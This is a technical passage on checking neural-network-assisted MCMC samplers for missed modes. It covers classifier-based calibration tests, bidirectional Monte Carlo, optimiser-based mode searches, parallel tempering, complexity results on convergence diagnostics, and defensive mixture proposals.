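A classifier can also compare the sampler with the correct posterior. If it cannot tell draws from the two apart better than by guessing, the distributions are probably close. For the observed data, the user doesn't have draws from the correct posterior. A trusted reference method could supply them, but Dax and colleagues note that reference methods require a lot of computation and may not have converged.

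*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) avoids this by training the classifier on simulated data sets and then applying it to the observed one.

1. Simulate many pairs of a true value θ and a data set x, none of them used to train the network.
2. For each x, take one draw from the sampler.
3. Train a classifier to estimate d(θ, x), the probability that θ is the true value rather than the sampler's draw.
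4. Run the sampler on the observed data, evaluate d at its draws, and average (d − ½)².
5. Shuffle the labels, retrain the classifier and repeat step 4, many times over, to find out how large this average can be by chance.

With unlimited data, the best possible classifier gives d = p(θ|x)/(p(θ|x) + q(θ|x)), where q is the distribution of the sampler's draws. The average in step 4 is then zero only if the sampler is correct for the observed data.

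Step 4 uses only the sampler's draws, but it can still reveal a missed mode. In the sign example, a sampler that never leaves A has twice the correct density there, so the best classifier gives d = 1/3 at every draw. The average is (1/3 − 1/2)², or about 0.028. The information comes from the simulated true values, half of which are positive. A smaller mode is much harder to detect. If B held 1 per cent of the posterior, the average would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

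Dax and colleagues point out that d/(1 − d) estimates the importance weight divided by the normalising constant Z. A user who can calculate the weight can therefore solve for Z, which gives the independent value needed to compare normalising constants. In this example, the weight and d/(1 − d) are both ½ throughout A, so Z is 1. The average weight is only ½, so half of the target is missing. However, any error in the classifier carries over to the estimate of Z.

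Linhart and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmark problems whose correct posteriors MCMC could sample. On Two Moons, whose posterior has two crescent-shaped modes, a version of the test designed for normalizing flows reached full detection power with 2,000 simulated pairs. To their surprise, a classifier test that used correct posterior draws needed 5,000. Across the benchmarks, though, the local tests were generally less sensitive than the one with correct draws. With networks trained on 100,000 simulations, the basic test's results correlated significantly with those from correct draws on only one of six problems. After that much training, the discrepancies were small enough to be confused with noise, so the test was a poor guide to which observations the network handled worst.

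They also applied the flow version to a model of brain signals with four parameters. SBC on the individual parameters found no fault. A coverage test showed that something was wrong on average, and the local test showed that the error grew as one parameter, the gain, moved from zero towards the edges of its prior range.

The flow version runs the simulated true values backwards through the network's map and checks whether the results follow the normal distribution the flow is supposed to start from. This saves computation, but the test never uses the points the network draws. A network that draws from B one time in ten would pass even when its map implies it should do so half the time. The basic version would detect the mismatch because it uses the network's actual draws.

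Both versions need enough simulated data sets that resemble the observed one. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, estimates that SBC and coverage tests typically need 1,000 to 10,000 simulations to be reliable. A fault that affects one data set in 10,000 will appear about once in 10,000 simulations. The classifier will then learn mostly from nearby data sets on which the sampler works, so it will give d ≈ ½ at the observed data even if the sampler fails there. Testing finished chains also requires an MCMC run for each simulated data set. At a minute per run, 10,000 runs take one processor about a week.

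### Discriminative calibration

Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, also train a classifier to separate true values from the sampler's draws, but they use it to measure the error. The user simulates many data sets, takes M draws for each, and holds some out for validation. The classifier's average log score on the validation set, plus a known constant, estimates a lower bound on a divergence between the correct posterior and the sampler's distribution. A better classifier gives a tighter bound.

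If the two classes have equal total weight, the constant is ln 2 and the quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. In the sign example, a sampler that never leaves A has a divergence of 0.22. In another version, the classifier has to pick out the true value from all M + 1 candidates, and the quantity approaches the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence as M grows. For a sampler that never leaves A, this quantity tends to ½ ln(M + 1), which keeps rising with M because the forward divergence is infinite.

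To test whether an error is real, the user shuffles the labels within each validation data set and recomputes the score. For independent draws, the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size, even if the classifier is poor. The classifier examines all parameters together and can use the likelihood and the network's density as extra inputs. On a normal model with 16 parameters, the test had more power than SBC with the usual correction for testing many parameters, and it sometimes matched SBC run with ten times as many simulations.

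Yao and Domke also tested networks that infer 14 cosmological parameters from galaxy surveys, where simulating one data set takes about 5,000 processor hours. For three kinds of observation, the divergences were 0.015, 0.076 and 0.068. Averaging five networks reduced them to 0.013, 0.044 and 0.035.

These figures are averages over simulated data sets, and Yao and Domke describe their measure as "global". They leave a version for a single observed data set to future work. Using the true values from posterior SBC would make the method more local, but no classifier could then detect a sampler restricted to S, because the two classes would have the same distribution.

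### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

A simulated data set comes with one exact posterior draw, the true value that generated it. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) uses this draw to bound the normalising constant Z from above and below.

The lower bound comes from *annealed importance sampling*, which starts with a draw from the prior and moves it through a series of distributions proportional to p(θ)p(y|θ)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1. At each stage it multiplies a running weight by the ratio of the new unnormalised density to the old one at the current point, then makes an MCMC move. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, so its logarithm is on average at most log Z, and exceeds log Z by more than b with probability below e^(−b).

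The upper bound comes from running the same procedure backwards, from the exact posterior draw to the prior. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so its negative logarithm is on average at least log Z. The two bounds converge as the number of intermediate stages grows, provided the MCMC moves can reach the whole space.

The average gap between the bounds puts an upper limit on the sampler's error. On average, the lower bound falls short of log Z by at least the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the sampler's final draw and the posterior, and the upper bound exceeds log Z by at least the forward divergence. The average gap is therefore at least the sum of these two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

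The sign example shows the principle with plain importance sampling instead of the series of stages. At ε = 10⁻⁶, nearly every draw from the network gives the estimate Z/2. If the true value is in A, the backward estimate is also Z/2 and the gap is zero. If the true value is in B, the backward estimate is 500,000Z and the gap between the logarithms is 13.8. Each case occurs half the time, so the average gap is 6.9, which is exactly the Jeffreys divergence. With ten simulated data sets, the chance that every true value is in A is about one in a thousand. But if the network outputs a false density that matches the posterior, both estimates are Z and the gap is zero.

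Grosse and colleagues report that the upper bound on the divergence was quite accurate on small problems where they could calculate the true value. They built the method into Stan and WebPPL, another probabilistic programming language, and used it to compare different ways of coding a matrix factorisation model. The method applies directly to annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, but not to an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings chain. They argue that the results can still guide the design of MCMC samplers, because many of the design choices are the same.

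For real data there is no exact posterior draw, and so no upper bound. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate the model's hyperparameters (the parameters that govern the distribution of the others) from the real data, simulate new data with these values, and measure the sampler's error on the simulated data. They then check that the sampler behaves consistently on the real and simulated data. The measured error applies to the real data only if similar behaviour means similar error. If the sampler missed a region of hyperparameters on the real data, the estimates would come from the region it does cover, and a test on the simulated data might never expose the omission.

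| Test | What it assumes about the sampler or the data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior SBC | Errors change when the sampler refits with more data | A region that every fit leaves out |
| Local classifier test | Enough simulated data sets resemble the observed one | Small modes, and faults tied to the observed data |
| Discriminative calibration | The average error is relevant to the observed data | Faults that affect few data sets |
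| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | The sampler's error is similar on simulated and real data, and its densities are correct | Faults tied to the real data, and false densities |

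## Searching for missed regions without the network, and why no search can certify a run

Most of the earlier checks use points that the network proposed or the chains reached, so they cannot detect mode B if neither ever enters it. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) avoids this problem, but only on simulated data sets, and posterior SBC cannot detect a region that the sampler always omits.

The user can calculate the unnormalised density π_u, and usually its derivatives, at any point, even one the network would never propose. They can therefore search the target directly for modes and compare what they find with the sampler's output. This should take less computation than building a better sampler, because the search needs only one point in each missed mode and an estimate of the mode's mass.

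### Searching for modes from many starting points

Xu turned this idea into a procedure.

1. Choose R starting points spread widely over the space, without using the network.
2. From each point, run an optimiser that climbs log π_u. Finish with a method that also uses second derivatives, and merge the results that reached the same peak.
3. Estimate the mass of each mode from the height and curvature of its peak.
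4. Divide each mass by the total, which gives mode j an estimated share p̂ⱼ of the target.
5. Assign each of the sampler's draws to the nearest mode, measuring distance relative to the mode's width in each direction. This gives mode j a share q̂ⱼ of the draws.
6. Add up p̂ⱼ − q̂ⱼ over the modes where it is positive. The sum estimates the missing mass.

Step 3 uses the Laplace approximation, which treats each mode as a normal distribution with the same height and curvature as the real peak. In d dimensions, the mass of a mode with its peak at xⱼ is

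mⱼ = π_u(xⱼ) (2π)^(d/2) / √det Aⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of −log π_u at the peak. In the two-mode example, each peak has height 0.2 and curvature 1, so each mode gets a mass of 0.2 × √(2π), or 0.5. If all 40,000 draws are in A, the sampler's shares are 1 and 0, and the estimated missing mass is 0.5, as it should be.

The calculation never uses the network's density, so it also works when that density is false. For the network that draws from B one time in ten but outputs a density with half its mass in A and half in B, the estimated missing mass is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. R-hat, the importance weights and posterior SBC all failed to detect this fault. Xu also applied the search to the Many-Well sampler that has no computable density and reaches only one of the 32 modes. The search estimated that sampler's missing mass with an average error of 0.003.

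In step 5, a user who relies on the chain should assign the chain's draws rather than the network's, because the two can have different missing mass. Suppose the network proposes B one time in ten and outputs its density correctly. The network's draws then have a missing mass of 0.4, but a long enough chain has almost none, because the accept/reject step restores the proportions.

The second derivatives in step 2 were essential. On a stretched target, an optimiser that used only the gradient stopped at points that were about 18 units apart but belonged to the same mode, and many of them were saddle points rather than peaks. The search would have counted these points as separate modes. With second derivatives, the search found all 32 modes and no others.

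The Laplace approximation can be poor for modes that are not close to normal, but step 4 uses only ratios of masses. If the approximation overestimates every mode's mass by a factor of two, the shares are still correct. Xu proved that if each mode's error factor is within a fraction η of a common factor, the estimated missing mass is wrong by at most 2η/(1 − η). For η = 0.1, the bound is 0.22. Many-Well has 32 modes of nearly the same non-normal shape, so the errors almost cancel there. They would not cancel if some modes were close to normal and others had long tails.

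### Testing whether the search is complete

The search can miss modes too, and its estimate of the missing mass can then be too low or too high. If it finds only A in the two-mode example, it assigns every draw to A and estimates a missing mass of zero. In another example of Xu's, three modes have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampler gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the missing mass is 0.2. If the search misses the third mode and assigns that mode's draws to the second, the estimate is 0.37.

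Xu therefore added a growth test, which compares the full search with one that uses a quarter as many starts. The search passes if the extra starts increase both the number of modes and their total mass by less than 10 per cent, and if modes that only one start reached hold less than 5 per cent of the mass. Xu originally compared only the mass, but a search that had found only four of eight modes passed with an error of 0.29. The thresholds are rules of thumb that Xu did not calibrate on other targets.

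The table gives the average error in the estimated missing mass for three 16-dimensional targets whose true missing mass Xu could calculate. The number in brackets is how many of five searches passed the growth test.

| Starts | Mixture of eight normals | Many-Well | Rotated and stretched Many-Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.196 (0) | 0.143 (0) | 0.132 (0) |
| 64 | 0.133 (1) | 0.040 (0) | 0.037 (0) |
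| 256 | 0.018 (1) | 0.0014 (1) | 0.0008 (0) |
| 1,024 | 0.0001 (3) | 0.0014 (5) | 0.0007 (5) |

Of the 60 searches, 16 passed, and 15 of those had errors of 0.01 or less. Many accurate searches failed, but the only harm to the user is extra computation.

With 256 starts, the search used 2.7 per cent of the computation used to train the sampler, and its error was about 0.001 on both versions of Many-Well. But only two of the fifteen searches of this size passed the growth test. Passing usually requires 1,024 starts, which use about four times as much computation (10.4 per cent of that used for training on the mixture of normals).

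A small estimate also requires a larger search. Step 6 drops negative differences, so random errors in the shares add up instead of cancelling. When a sampler missed nothing in the eight-normal mixture, the estimated missing mass was 0.098 with 256 starts and 0.006 with 1,024.

The search takes longer in higher dimensions because the matrix of second derivatives gets larger. On Many-Well, search time rose from 2.7 per cent of training time in 16 dimensions to 18.7 per cent in 128, while the error stayed between 0.001 and 0.002. If this trend continued, at about 700 dimensions the search would take as long as training. Xu suggests that approximating the curvature would shorten the search but did not try it.

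### Modes that the optimiser rarely reaches

Each mode has a *basin of attraction*, the set of points from which climbing uphill leads to its peak. If a random start lands in B's basin with probability α, a search with R random starts misses B with probability (1 − α)^R. For α = 0.001 and 1,024 starts, this is 36 per cent. The growth test does not detect these misses, because B is absent from both the smaller and the larger search.

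A basin can easily be this small in high dimensions. If B's basin covers half of the starting range in each direction, α is about 0.001 in 10 dimensions and about one in a billion in 30. As with the starting points of chains, B's mass doesn't affect this calculation. Łatuszyński and colleagues report that there is no satisfactory theory of how to find every basin, or of when this is feasible.

The search still makes deliberate concealment harder. A supplier who could otherwise hide any mode by making ε small enough now also needs the mode to have a small basin. The basins depend on the target, which the supplier's network cannot change.

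Using a single start is much riskier. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe a small regression model with two linked equations, whose likelihood has two peaks of nearly equal height. The standard fitting algorithm took 38 iterations to reach the slightly lower peak, where the two regression coefficients are 0.78 and 1.54. At the other peak, they are 2.76 and 2.50. Both peaks hold a substantial share of the probability, so reporting only one would understate the uncertainty.

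Xu also tried the search on a realistic physical target, a cluster of 13 atoms that attract each other at moderate distances and repel each other at short ones. This system has roughly 1,500 local energy minima, each a mode of the distribution. Each of five searches, run from 6,000 starts, found between 413 and 446 minima, including the lowest.

The procedure nevertheless failed. Moving or rotating the whole cluster does not change its energy, so the density is flat in six directions and the Laplace mass is undefined. Xu applied the standard correction from chemical physics, but a search that used little computation found too little of the mass except at low temperature.

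| Inverse temperature | Share of the mass in the heaviest mode | Share found with 500 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% ± 24 | 3% ± 3 |
| 3 | 65% ± 23 | 4% ± 4 |
| 5 | 82% ± 16 | 63% ± 33 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

These shares are optimistic because they are relative to the minima found with 6,000 starts, not to all 1,500. At an inverse temperature of 8, the search works, but a single mode holds all the mass, so a sampler has no other mode to miss. At 5 or below, several modes matter and the search is unreliable. At high temperature, the optimiser seldom reached the heaviest modes, which were broad and gently curved, although Xu had expected them to be easy to find.

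The evidence for the method comes from synthetic targets in a single preprint, with no known independent replication. It also can't be used on discrete spaces such as phylogenetic trees, because it needs second derivatives, which aren't defined there.

### Parallel tempering

A user can also search with a sampler that doesn't use the network. *Parallel tempering* is a common choice for targets with several modes. It runs L chains at once, each sampling a density proportional to π^β for a different *inverse temperature* β. The coldest chain has β = 1 and samples the target itself, while the hottest has β close to 0 and samples a nearly flat version of it.

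1. Each chain makes ordinary local moves on its own version of the target.
2. The sampler picks two neighbouring chains, one at β with current point x and one at the lower value β′ with current point x′, and proposes to swap their points.
3. It accepts the swap with probability min(1, (π(x′)/π(x))^(β−β′)), which preserves all the distributions.
4. The user keeps only the draws at β = 1.

In the two-mode example, flattening to β = 0.1 raises the density midway between the peaks from 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.3 of the peak density, so a chain with local moves crosses easily between the modes. Swaps then carry points in B down to the coldest chain, and the user can compare the share of that chain's draws in each mode with the sampler's.

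The temperatures need some tuning. If neighbouring values of β are too far apart, the sampler rejects nearly all swaps. Too many levels slow it down, because a point wanders up and down at random and takes on the order of L² swaps to get from the hottest chain to the coldest, where L is the number of levels. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe a newer scheme that alternates between swapping even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs, which reduces the number of swaps to about L when tuned well. On the regression model with two peaks, tempering with five levels found both modes in about a second.

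Xu used parallel tempering with 16 levels to check a Many-Well sampler that missed 98.5 per cent of the mass. After 3,000 steps, the estimate matched the true value to four decimal places, but tempering had used 15.7 times as much computation as the mode search, whose error was 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, tempering had used 5.2 times as much computation as the search and had an error of 0.012. Tempering may be worth the extra computation because it needs no second derivatives, does not assume that modes are close to normal, and also works on discrete spaces.

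### Annealed sequential Monte Carlo

Xu used *annealed sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) to get an independent value of Z. Like annealed importance sampling, SMC weights and moves points through a sequence of flattened distributions, but it does this with a whole population at once. When the weights become too uneven, it duplicates points with large weights and drops those with small weights.

Xu calculated the missing mass by comparing this value of Z with the network's own estimate. The table compares the best SMC settings with a mode search of 256 starts. It lists the computation each used as a percentage of the computation used to train the sampler.

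| Target | Mode search | Annealed SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of eight normals | error 0.018, cost 2.7% | error 0.015, cost 70.5% |
| Many-Well | error 0.0014, cost 2.7% | error 0.008, cost 282% |
| Rotated and stretched Many-Well | error 0.0008, cost 2.7% | error 0.111, cost 282% |

SMC was slightly more accurate on the mixture of normals, but it took 26 times as much computation. The comparison depends heavily on how well the alternative method is tuned. Xu first tried a simpler annealing method, which performed so badly that the mode search seemed to have a 200-fold advantage. Switching to full SMC reduced that advantage by about a factor of ten.

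A user could also count the final SMC points in each mode instead of estimating Z. This would reveal wrong proportions as well as missing modes, provided the SMC population had not lost a mode during the run.

### Targets on which tempering is slow

Flattening the target makes valleys easier to cross, but it also changes how much mass each mode has. *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) showed that this change can make tempering exponentially slow.

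Their main example is an equal mixture of two normals in M dimensions with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₂ is smaller. If the modes are well separated, the ratio of the narrow mode's mass to the wide mode's at inverse temperature β is about

(σ₂/σ₁)^(M(1−β)).

At β = 1, the ratio is 1. If the narrow mode is half as wide as the other and M is 50, the ratio at β = 0.1 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The hot chains move freely but practically never visit the narrow mode, because it has almost no mass at their temperature. At the cold levels, the mode has plenty of mass, but local moves can't cross the valley to reach it.

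Woodard and colleagues proved that no choice of temperatures avoids this problem. The narrow mode's share is exponentially small in M when β is below ½, and the chance of a local move between the modes is exponentially small when β is ½ or more. The same mechanism explains why tempering is slow on the Potts model, in which each site of a magnet takes one of three or more states.

The usual warning signs do not appear in this example. Users of tempering generally monitor how often swaps succeed and whether the hottest chain moves freely, and both can look normal. If every chain starts in the wide mode, R-hat and the autocorrelations also look normal. Woodard and colleagues suspect that no method can reliably find very narrow peaks at unknown locations in high dimensions.

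Annealed SMC that uses the same flattened distributions should have the same problem. When the narrow mode holds only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the probability at an early stage, a population of a million points would almost certainly have none there, and local moves at later stages would rarely add any.

A benchmark by Łatuszyński and colleagues shows the effect in moderate dimensions. They sampled two equally weighted normals, one with half the variance of the other. In four or more dimensions, a random walk found only one mode. Up to 32 dimensions, parallel tempering with five levels did nearly as well as JAMS, a sampler that first searches for modes with an optimiser and then jumps between those it has found. In 64 dimensions, tempering became much less accurate and took 205 minutes, while JAMS remained accurate and took 26. For this target, the mass ratio at β = 0.1 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in 32 dimensions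 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in 64.

An optimiser does not depend on a mode's mass in the flattened distribution, so it can find some modes that tempering misses. But narrow modes often have small basins of attraction, so both methods may miss them.

### Testing convergence is hard in general

All these searches can fail. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2011) proved that there is very unlikely to be a cleverer diagnostic that always succeeds.

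They give the diagnostic the chain's complete rule, which is far more information than the output of a run. The rule is a program that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state, and a short program can describe a chain with 2^100 states. The diagnostic must answer yes if the chain is close to its target by time t, and no if it is still far away at some later time ct. Either answer is acceptable in between. In the first two rows of the table, the diagnostic also receives a correct upper bound on the mixing time, and its running time may grow polynomially with this bound.

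| Question | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chain near its target by time t from a given start? | SZK-hard | At least as hard as deciding whether two programs with random output have nearly the same output distribution |
| Is it near its target by time t from every start? | coNP-hard | At least as hard as deciding that a logical formula has no solution |
| Is it near its target by time t from every start, with no bound on the mixing time? | PSPACE-complete | As hard as the hardest problems that a computer with limited memory but unlimited time can solve |

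Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any of these problems. An efficient test for every start, for example, would imply that P = NP.

The proof for a given start uses two programs that each print a random string. The chain's state is a string and a counter between 1 and m. If the counter is 1, the chain replaces the string with new output from the first program. If it is 2, the chain uses the second program. Otherwise, it keeps the string. The chain then draws a new counter value at random. In the long run, the string is equally likely to have come from either program.

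Suppose the counter starts at 1, so the string after one step comes from the first program. If both programs have the same output distribution, the chain has already reached its target. If they never print the same string, the distance from the target starts at ½ and shrinks by a factor of (m − 2)/m per step. With m = 1,000, it stays above ¼ for about 350 steps. Any diagnostic that can tell these cases apart also solves the problem of comparing the programs. Comparing output samples does not solve that problem in general, because the strings can be so long that neither program ever repeats one.

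The proof for every start uses a random walk that may contain a trap. The states are strings of n bits, and the chain flips one random bit at a time or stays put. Each string is a possible solution to a logical formula with n variables. Bhatnagar and colleagues make the chain very unlikely to leave any string that solves the formula. If there is no solution, the chain converges in about n log n steps from any start. If there is one, a chain that starts there stays for a long time. With 100 variables, they could set the chance of leaving to one in a million per step. A diagnostic can confirm that the chain converges quickly from every start only by establishing that none of the 2^100 strings is a solution.

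The trap in this proof has almost no effect on averages. In the 100-variable example, a single solution would hold less than 10⁻²⁴ of the target's mass, so a chain that started elsewhere would still give accurate averages. The coNP result therefore concerns guarantees that must hold from the worst starting point, and does not show that hidden modes of large mass are equally hard to rule out. The SZK result is closer to the user's situation because it fixes the starting point, and the region the chain has yet to reach can hold half of the target's mass.

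The PSPACE proof turns a computation into a chain that moves between the computer's internal states. The chain either mixes quickly or has to pass through a very weak link, depending on whether the computation accepts. The result also covers chains with exponentially long mixing times, which few practitioners would try to run.

### What a single run can show

A user who sees only the output of one run has much less information than these diagnostics use. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) shows that, without further assumptions about the chain, no procedure can estimate the mixing time from one run to within a constant factor unless the number of steps in the run is at least about the number of states times the relaxation time.

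In an expanded version, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) prove a simpler bound using two chains with two states each. Both chains leave state 1 with the same small probability, say one in a million. A visit to state 2 lasts about one step on average in one chain and two steps in the other, so their spectral gaps are about 1 and ½. A run of 250,000 steps that starts in state 1 has a 78 per cent chance of never reaching state 2, in which case the output is the same for both chains. Any method of estimating the gap must therefore be badly wrong for at least one of the chains in a large share of runs.

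The two-mode network at ε = 10⁻⁶ is a more extreme version of this, because its visits to B last a million steps instead of one or two. A run that stays in A looks the same in all three cases.

Their results are more encouraging for small chains. Estimating the spectral gap takes at most about 1/(π*·gap) steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where π* is the probability of the least likely state. They also show how to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run, by estimating each state's transition probabilities from the visits to that state. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the number of visits, not on the unknown mixing time, so the interval is valid for a run of any length.

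The procedure needs a complete list of the states. In the two-mode example, the sequence of modes is itself a two-state Markov chain, so a user who knows about B can apply the procedure. If the run never leaves A, there are no visits to B from which to estimate how long the chain stays there, and the interval is too wide to be useful, as it should be. A user who doesn't know about B would list only one state and have nothing to estimate.

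Users of MCMC can also restart the chain from any state they choose, which makes the problem easier than learning from a single run. But the known methods take more work as the number of states grows, and continuous targets have infinitely many states.

### Why finitely many evaluations cannot exclude unseen mass

A mode search evaluates the target directly, so the limits on learning from a chain's output do not apply. But Xu proved that such a search cannot certify its answer either. For any target and any algorithm that evaluates the density and its first two derivatives at N points to finite precision, there is a second target that gives the same readings at all N points but has nearly all of its mass elsewhere. This holds even if the algorithm uses earlier results to choose each new point.

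The proof adds a narrow normal bump to the target, far enough from every evaluated point that it changes the values there by less than the precision of the evaluations. The algorithm therefore receives the same values for both targets, follows the same steps and gives the same estimate. One target may have no missing mass while nearly all of the other's mass is missing, so the estimate must be wrong by nearly ½ or more for at least one of them. A smooth bump that is exactly zero outside a small ball would work even if the evaluations had unlimited precision.

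High-dimensional spaces have plenty of room for such a bump. In d dimensions, N balls of radius r cannot cover a ball whose radius is more than N^(1/d) times r. In one dimension, a thousand points spaced two units apart can cover a line 2,000 units long so that every region of radius greater than 1 centred on the line contains at least one of them. In 50 dimensions, N^(1/d) is only 1.74 for a trillion points, so wherever the user places them, any ball of radius 1.8 contains the centre of a region of radius 1 that none of them has entered.

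The argument holds only if the user knows nothing that would rule out the bump. For example, if the formula for log π_u limits how steeply it can rise, a very tall bump cannot lie close to a point where the user has measured a low density. But the number of points needed to rule out such a bump everywhere still grows exponentially with the dimension.

### What worst-case results leave open

Assuming standard conjectures about computation, the hardness results show that no efficient diagnostic works for every chain. They do not show that any particular posterior is hard to sample or check. The chains in the proofs encode logical formulas and arbitrary programs, and most statistical models have more structure than those formulas and programs.

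For some structured targets, mathematicians have proved that tempering is fast. *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, the 2009 companion to the paper on slow tempering, covers several mixtures of normals and the mean-field Ising model, in which every magnetic spin interacts with every other. For mixtures of normals with equal variances, tempering takes time polynomial in the dimension, although local moves alone take exponentially long. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) proves a similar result for simulated tempering, which moves one chain up and down the temperatures instead of running several. Its bounds are also polynomial in the distance between the components and in the logarithm of the required accuracy.

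Symmetry can help even more, because when a model has interchangeable groups, the user can calculate where the relabelled copies of each mode are without any search. If the modes are the local minima of a function of only a few variables, a grid over those variables may find all of them.

To use any of these results, the user has to know that the target has the required structure, and a search can't establish this. Suppose a user finds five modes of equal width and concludes that tempering should be fast. If there were also a sixth, much narrower mode, the theorem would not apply, and both the tempering run and the search would probably miss that mode.

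## Building the sampler so that the network cannot hide much

No search can prove that a run has missed nothing, but the designer of a sampler can limit how much depends on the network. If the network controls only where the sampler proposes points, it can slow convergence but cannot change the distribution the chain converges to. The designer can also cap the slowdown.

### Adding a broad component to the proposal

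The sampler can draw a share α of its proposals from a simple, fixed distribution q₀ that the user has chosen, and the rest from the network:

q(x) = (1 − α) q_net(x) + α q₀(x).

A *defensive mixture* draws each proposal from a distribution q₀ with probability α and from the network otherwise. The mixture's density q is never smaller than αq₀, so the weight π/q is never larger than π/(αq₀), however badly the network was trained. The acceptance formula must use the density of the whole mixture, so the sampler has to evaluate the network's density even at points that came from q₀.

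In the two-mode example with ε = 10⁻⁶, let α be 0.1 and let q₀ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 240. About 1 per cent of its draws fall between 2 and 8, where nearly all of B's mass lies. The chance that a proposal lands in B rises from 10⁻⁶ to

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻³.

About 40 of the 40,000 proposals now land in B, compared with an expected 0.04 before. If we ignore the wrong shape of q₀ within B, the chains behave as they would with ε = 10⁻³. They almost certainly reach B, and they switch modes about 40 times in total, for about 20 visits to B. The chain ESS for B's share is also about 40, so the standard error is about 0.08. This is too large for a precise estimate, but the user now knows that B exists and that the run should be longer.

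The protection reduces efficiency only slightly. A tenth of the proposals are mostly wasted, and the largest weight rises by at most 11 per cent because q is also at least 0.9 q_net.

In low dimensions, the mixture also gives a guaranteed run length. No weight in this example exceeds about 1,200, so by Mengersen and Tweedie's bound the distance from the target falls below 0.01 within about 5,500 steps. With the network alone, it took 2.3 million. Calculating such a bound requires an upper limit on π_u/q₀ and a lower limit on Z. If q₀ is the prior, π_u/q₀ is the likelihood, which sometimes has a known maximum. The average of π_u/q₀ over draws from q₀ is an unbiased estimate of Z and is never negative, so it exceeds twenty times Z at most one time in twenty. One twentieth of this average is therefore a lower limit on Z with 95 per cent confidence.

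This works poorly in high dimensions. In the earlier ten-parameter model, the data are compatible with only a tenth of the prior for each parameter. If q₀ is the prior, the largest weight can be about 10¹¹, and the guarantee requires a run of about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Only one proposal in 10¹¹ comes from q₀ and lands in the right region, so q₀ adds nothing useful even to a network with ε = 10⁻⁶. Łatuszyński and colleagues warn that even simple jumps between known modes fail as the dimension grows.

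The user can improve q₀ by centring parts of it on modes found by a search that does not use the network, but this protects only those modes. Hackett and colleagues mention a version that draws the defensive proposals from a stored set of target samples. In that version q is at least απ, so no weight exceeds 1/α, whatever the dimension. But the acceptance formula then needs the normalised density, and hence Z, and the stored set must already cover B.

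A defensive mixture barely corrects for a false density. If the network draws from B one time in ten but outputs a density split equally between A and B, the chain gives B 10 per cent of the mass. Adding a defensive mixture with α = 0.1 and a q₀ that puts 1 per cent of its mass in each mode raises B's share only to 10.1 per cent.

### Alternating network moves with local moves

If two kinds of move each preserve the target, alternating between them on a fixed schedule also preserves it. Each keeps its own accept/reject step, so the designer can combine existing samplers without modifying them. Gabrié, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) alternated local moves with proposals from a flow and trained the flow on the chain's draws during the run. Ciarella, Trinquier and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo fails at sampling computationally hard problems* that this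 worked on problems with two stable states separated by a high barrier.

Local moves mainly help with small regions that the network underweights. Hackett and colleagues shortened their rejection streaks with occasional steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These steps also carried the chain into the badly modelled region more often, because the region must keep its correct share of the draws. Each local update moved about 0.03 per cent of the target's mass into the region, which holds only 0.05 per cent, and later updates quickly moved that mass out again. The chain therefore made many short visits instead of a few extremely long ones.

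Local steps help less when the network misses a whole mode. If half of the 40,000 steps in the two-mode example are random-walk steps of size 1, the chance that at least one chain reaches B rises from 4 to about 16 per cent. If the modes were at −10 and +10, the local steps would make practically no difference.

Alternating local and network moves also removes a warning sign. A chain that uses only network moves gets stuck at a single point when it enters B. With local moves in between, it moves around B normally even though the sampler still rejects nearly every network proposal. The user should therefore record acceptances and rejection streaks separately for each kind of move.

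Moves based on known structure are much more effective. The two-mode target is symmetric, so the sampler always accepts a move from x to −x. One such move every hundred steps makes each chain switch modes a hundred times, however small ε is. For modes that are not mirror images, Hackett and colleagues describe random shifts by the distance between them. The sampler must be able to propose the reverse of every shift, and an accept/reject step corrects for the difference in density.

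### Random numbers, densities and starting points

The program that runs the chain can treat the network as a fixed function and make all the random choices itself. With a flow, the program draws z and applies the map T. With an autoregressive model, it draws each coordinate from the probabilities the network outputs. Del Bono, Ricci-Tersenghi and Zamponi (2025), in *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization*, used a simple autoregressive network on grids of magnetic spins.

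If the program makes these draws, the density it computes is the density of the distribution it draws from. When the network outputs equal probabilities for A and B, the program then proposes states in A and B equally often, and the false 10 per cent cannot arise. This is worthwhile even when nobody suspects the supplier. When Del Bono and colleagues left the ratio of proposal densities out of the acceptance formula, their sampler performed much worse.

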